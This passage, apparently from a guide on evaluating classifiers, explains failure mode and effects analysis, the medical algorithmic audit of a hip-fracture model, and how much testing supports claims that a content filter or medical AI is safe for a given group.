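The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy in BELLS-O. Waibl and colleagues gave every general-purpose model the same short instruction to classify a text as harmful or not. In a separate test on requests, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might therefore do better on privacy and self-harm, its two blind spots, with a different instruction. An operator who uses a general-purpose model as a filter needs to test it with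 the exact instruction they plan to use, and again whenever that instruction changes.

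## Deciding where a classifier is unsafe to use

After measuring a filter's failures, an operator has to decide which ones to address first and which messages the filter shouldn't handle at all. Engineers made similar decisions about machines long before classifiers existed, and hospitals now use one of those engineering methods to assess medical AI.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), goes back to the 1940s by some accounts. *Prioritization of Medical Errors in Patient Safety Management* instead credits NASA with designing it in 1960, and reports that Ford adopted it in 1977. A team works through four steps:

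1. List the ways in which each part of a process could fail, with the cause and effect of each.
2. Rate each failure mode, often from 1 to 10, on severity (how much harm it does), occurrence (how often it happens) and detectability (how hard it is to notice in time).
3. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, which can range from 1 to 1,000, and rank the failure modes by it.
4. Act on the failure modes at the top of the list, then rate them again.

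*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* works through an example for AI in a hospital. A wrong prediction from a model that isn't robust scores 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, which multiply to a risk priority number of 240, the highest in the example. A wrong prediction due to a hardware failure scores 1, 5 and 1, for a risk priority number of 5. Most of the difference comes from detectability, because staff would almost certainly notice broken hardware.

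A team can rank only the failures it has thought of. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, researchers asked language models to suggest failure modes for software that helps plan radiotherapy. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, they had 79 failure modes that earlier analyses of the software had not listed.

### Why multiplying the ratings is a problem

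The ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* explains that a rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2 but not twice as high, so multiplying ratings has no clear meaning. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed".

Suppose the team responsible for the fictional filter rates three failure modes from 1 to 5.

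| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| Threats in the dialect delivered | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Mild insults delivered | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Blocked messages rank first. But the team could just as well have numbered the five severity levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The threats would then score 80 and the blocked messages would still score 45, so the order would reverse without anyone changing their mind about any of the failures.

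The numbers also look more precise than they are, which *Assessment of the Exposure of Turkey Farmers to Antimicrobial Resistance* calls a fictitious increase in resolution. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 of the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000.

Several alternatives avoid multiplying the ratings. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) ranks failures directly from the qualitative ratings. HBK, an engineering company, describes action priority tables, in which a team looks up a failure's combination of ratings to see how urgent the failure is. PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods* describes a ranking that starts with the failures that no other failure outranks on both severity and probability. In the table above, the threats and the blocked messages would both be in this top group, and both outrank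 the mild insults. A team can also act on every failure with the highest severity rating, whatever its risk priority number, as researchers did for the handling of trial drugs in *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*.

Evaluators of classifiers can often do better by counting failures instead of rating them. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter's 60 misses in the dialect weigh 600 and its 450 false alarms weigh 450, so the dialect comes first. Counts can be multiplied this way because 60 misses are twice as many as 30. They can become outdated, though, and *State of the AI* recommends monitoring after deployment to correct estimates of how often failures happen.

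### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues made FMEA part of their medical algorithmic audit, which they adapted from a framework for companies that audit their own AI. The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, what effect it should have on patients' care, and which outcomes are unacceptable.
2. **Mapping.** They trace what happens to the data and the patient before and after the system gives its answer. They then list what could go wrong and rank the risks.
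3. **Artifact collection.** They gather test data, a description of the training data, the results of earlier tests, and the model itself or a way to run it on new cases.
4. **Testing.** They read through the errors to look for patterns, measure performance on different kinds of patient and case, and alter inputs to see how the answers change.
5. **Reflection.** They decide whether the hospital should continue, restrict or stop using the system, and plan the next audit.

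Liu and colleagues warn that a risk priority number doesn't measure safety, and that auditors shouldn't set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable. They use the number only to decide what to examine first. It can help auditors decide, for example, whether a suspected failure justifies labelling more cases.

They also argue that developers and hospitals should do the audit together. Hospitals usually can't retrain the model, as developers can, but they know what happens to a patient after a wrong answer and can change where they use the system.

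### The hip-fracture audit

The example here is the hip-fracture model from the first section. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested it on 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. Its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

For the FMEA, the auditors rated severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. The highest severity rating meant possible injury or death, and the highest occurrence rating meant several times a day. They did not rate detectability because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to notice, so nearly all the failures would have had the same rating.

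The model's performance by age, sex and fracture type showed nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked through the ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The researchers searched all 400 X-rays for similar cases and found six, three of which the model had misclassified. The 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 19% to 81%, and the radiologist had defined the group after seeing the errors. The researchers reply that the audit is meant to find possible failures, not to prove them, which is a fair defence as long as someone does the follow-up test.

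The model also missed a fracture in which the bone had moved far out of place. The researchers suggest that the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth curve like that of a healthy hip, but acknowledge that one error can't establish this.

On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the model still ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.980, but at the chosen threshold of 0.62 it caught only 75% of fractures, down from 95.5%. The researchers concluded that this would make the model unusable there. Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 would have raised sensitivity to 97% and caused false alarms on 12% of the hips without fractures. The researchers chose this lower threshold using the same 81 X-rays, so a hospital would need to check it on new ones.

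The system already recognises hips with metal implants and refuses to assess them. This is a large restriction, since implants accounted for 27% of the hip images from the Adelaide hospital that supplied the data. For abnormal bones, Liu and colleagues recommend further monitoring after the audit, and excluding such cases if they prove to be a failure mode. Exclusion would work only if staff could identify these patients before the model assessed their X-rays.

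In 2022, Kale, Liu and Denniston published a plan to apply the audit to DERM, a skin cancer tool already in use at hospitals in Birmingham, England. The plan includes interviews with the people involved to find out whether the audit helps them detect and report safety problems.

### What to do about the dialect

The fictional filter misses 60 of every 100 harmful messages in the dialect, and 45 of those 60 misses are confident errors. Neither its overall miss rate of 10% nor a confidence cut-off of 95% protects the people who receive these messages. The table compares possible responses per 10,000 messages, assuming that moderators recognise 90% of the harmful messages they read.

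| Response | Harmful dialect messages delivered (of 100) | Effect on harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 60 | None |
| Lower the threshold to 0.05 for all messages | 45 | 610 more blocked |
| Stop filtering the dialect | 100 | 15 fewer blocked |
| Have moderators read every dialect message the filter lets through | 6 | 285 delayed |

Lowering the filter's threshold more than doubles the number of false alarms, and the filter still misses most of the threats in the dialect that it missed before. It gives many threats in the dialect the same very low scores as harmless messages, so a threshold low enough to catch them all could block thousands of harmless messages. Lowering the threshold works for the hip-fracture model at Stanford because that model still ranks fractures above healthy hips.

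Excluding a condition is safe only if something better replaces the classifier there. A hospital that excludes patients with abnormal bones still has radiologists to read their X-rays. If the operator stops filtering the dialect without a replacement, recipients lose the protection of the 40 correct answers and are worse off than before. Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusions can create a two-tier system, in which some groups regularly get worse care.

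Collecting more dialect messages and retraining the filter could fix the cause, but it protects nobody in the meantime. Only testing the new filter can show how much retraining helped and whether it made the filter worse at something else. The best plan is therefore to send the dialect messages to moderators now and use their decisions to label the data for retraining.

This plan depends on recognising the dialect. If software identifies only 90% of dialect messages, moderators see about 54 of the 60 misses and catch about 49, so 11 harmful messages get through instead of 6.

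Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a hard stop, a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately takes the system out of use. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to argue for an exception. The fictional operator could decide, for example, to return all dialect messages to moderators if a retrained filter misses more than 10% of the harmful ones in any month.

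### How much testing shows that a classifier is safe

Suppose the operator retrains the filter and tests it on 300 new harmful messages in the dialect, and it catches them all. The true miss rate may still not be zero. If the filter misses a share p of such messages, the probability that it catches all of n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 messages, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any higher miss rate would produce a perfect result even less often, so the operator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than about 1%. In general, the limit is:

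1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Harmful messages tested, with none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among the 300 messages would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. With no misses, the Wilson interval from earlier sections gives a slightly different limit, 1.3%, because it is approximate and two-sided.

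Only 1% of the messages in the fictional test set are both harmful and in the dialect. To collect 300 of them, moderators would have to read about 30,000 unfiltered messages, or 1,200 if they could pick out the dialect first.

The limit also applies only to messages like those tested, so it doesn't cover slang that appears next year. Testing 300 messages from three senders gives much weaker evidence than testing 300 from 300 different senders. If the developers retrain the filter on the messages it missed, they need new messages for the next test.

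Evaluators also have to divide the number of errors by the number of cases in which someone would rely on the classifier. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a silent trial, in which software assesses real patients' X-rays but nobody acts on its results. Over a year at five hospital sites in the UK, the software processed 63,083 chest X-rays and called 12,422 of them normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues divide these by all the X-rays and report a rate of 0.05%. But a hospital that wanted to give normal X-rays lower priority would rely on the software only for the 12,422, and the miss rate among those is 0.25%, five times as high.

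### A US requirement to report differences between groups

Developers of some medical devices have to describe the limits of safe use. Liu and colleagues quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on premarket approval, its process for the highest-risk devices. Under this guidance, developers have to describe the disease or condition the device is for and the patients it is intended for. The labelling should also mention any differences between patient groups, for example by gender, race or ethnicity.

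The passage calls for disclosure but sets no minimum accuracy for any group. It also has little effect if nobody has looked for differences between groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so they could not have reported even a large difference.

Official authorisation is limited evidence that a device is safe for a particular group. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness.

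### Regions with no recorded failures

A lack of recorded failures in some region, such as a dialect or a type of patient, is evidence that a classifier is safe there only if somebody would have recorded a failure had it been unsafe. That is plausible only if the classifier has handled many cases from the region and people notice its errors.

Small tests often miss failures. If a filter misses 10% of harmful messages in some dialect, a test with five such messages has only a 41% chance of revealing even one miss. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends that subgroup audits report their statistical power, the probability of detecting a problem of a given size if it exists.

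Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Its sensitivity was 100% at two of ten test sites, but the lower end of the 95% interval was 99.0% at one and 92.5% at the other. At the second site, the system could therefore have been missing one case in 13.

Tests of ChestLink, software that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, show how serious errors can appear when a test gets larger. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which the researchers found no major mistakes. But the software would have removed at most 28% of the normal X-rays from radiologists' workload. Even if every patient's X-ray had been normal, that is only about 430 X-rays, and finding no major mistakes among them is compatible with a rate of up to 0.7%.

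AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger test in Birmingham, in which the software called 9,821 X-rays normal. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of them, and 15 of these disagreements, or 0.15% of the 9,821 X-rays, were clinically significant. The Danish test was too small to rule out errors this rare, so the two results are compatible. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview published by ChestLink's developer, Oxipit, the leader of the Birmingham study recommends a silent trial before full deployment.

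Failures can also go unrecorded after deployment. People who receive threats in the dialect may not report them, or may not know that a filter should have caught them. A year without complaints is therefore weak evidence that the filter catches these threats, however many messages it has handled.

Nobody can test every region, so some extrapolation is unavoidable, and it is reasonable to expect similar performance on similar cases. A filter that does well on threats sent in the morning will probably do well on those sent in the afternoon. But similarity is hard to judge from outside the model. The hip-fracture model, for example, outperformed radiologists overall but misclassified half of the abnormal bones.

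Suppose the test set contains five harmful messages in a second dialect, and the filter catches all five. The operator should list that dialect as untested rather than safe, and have moderators read messages in that dialect until there are enough results to judge the filter.
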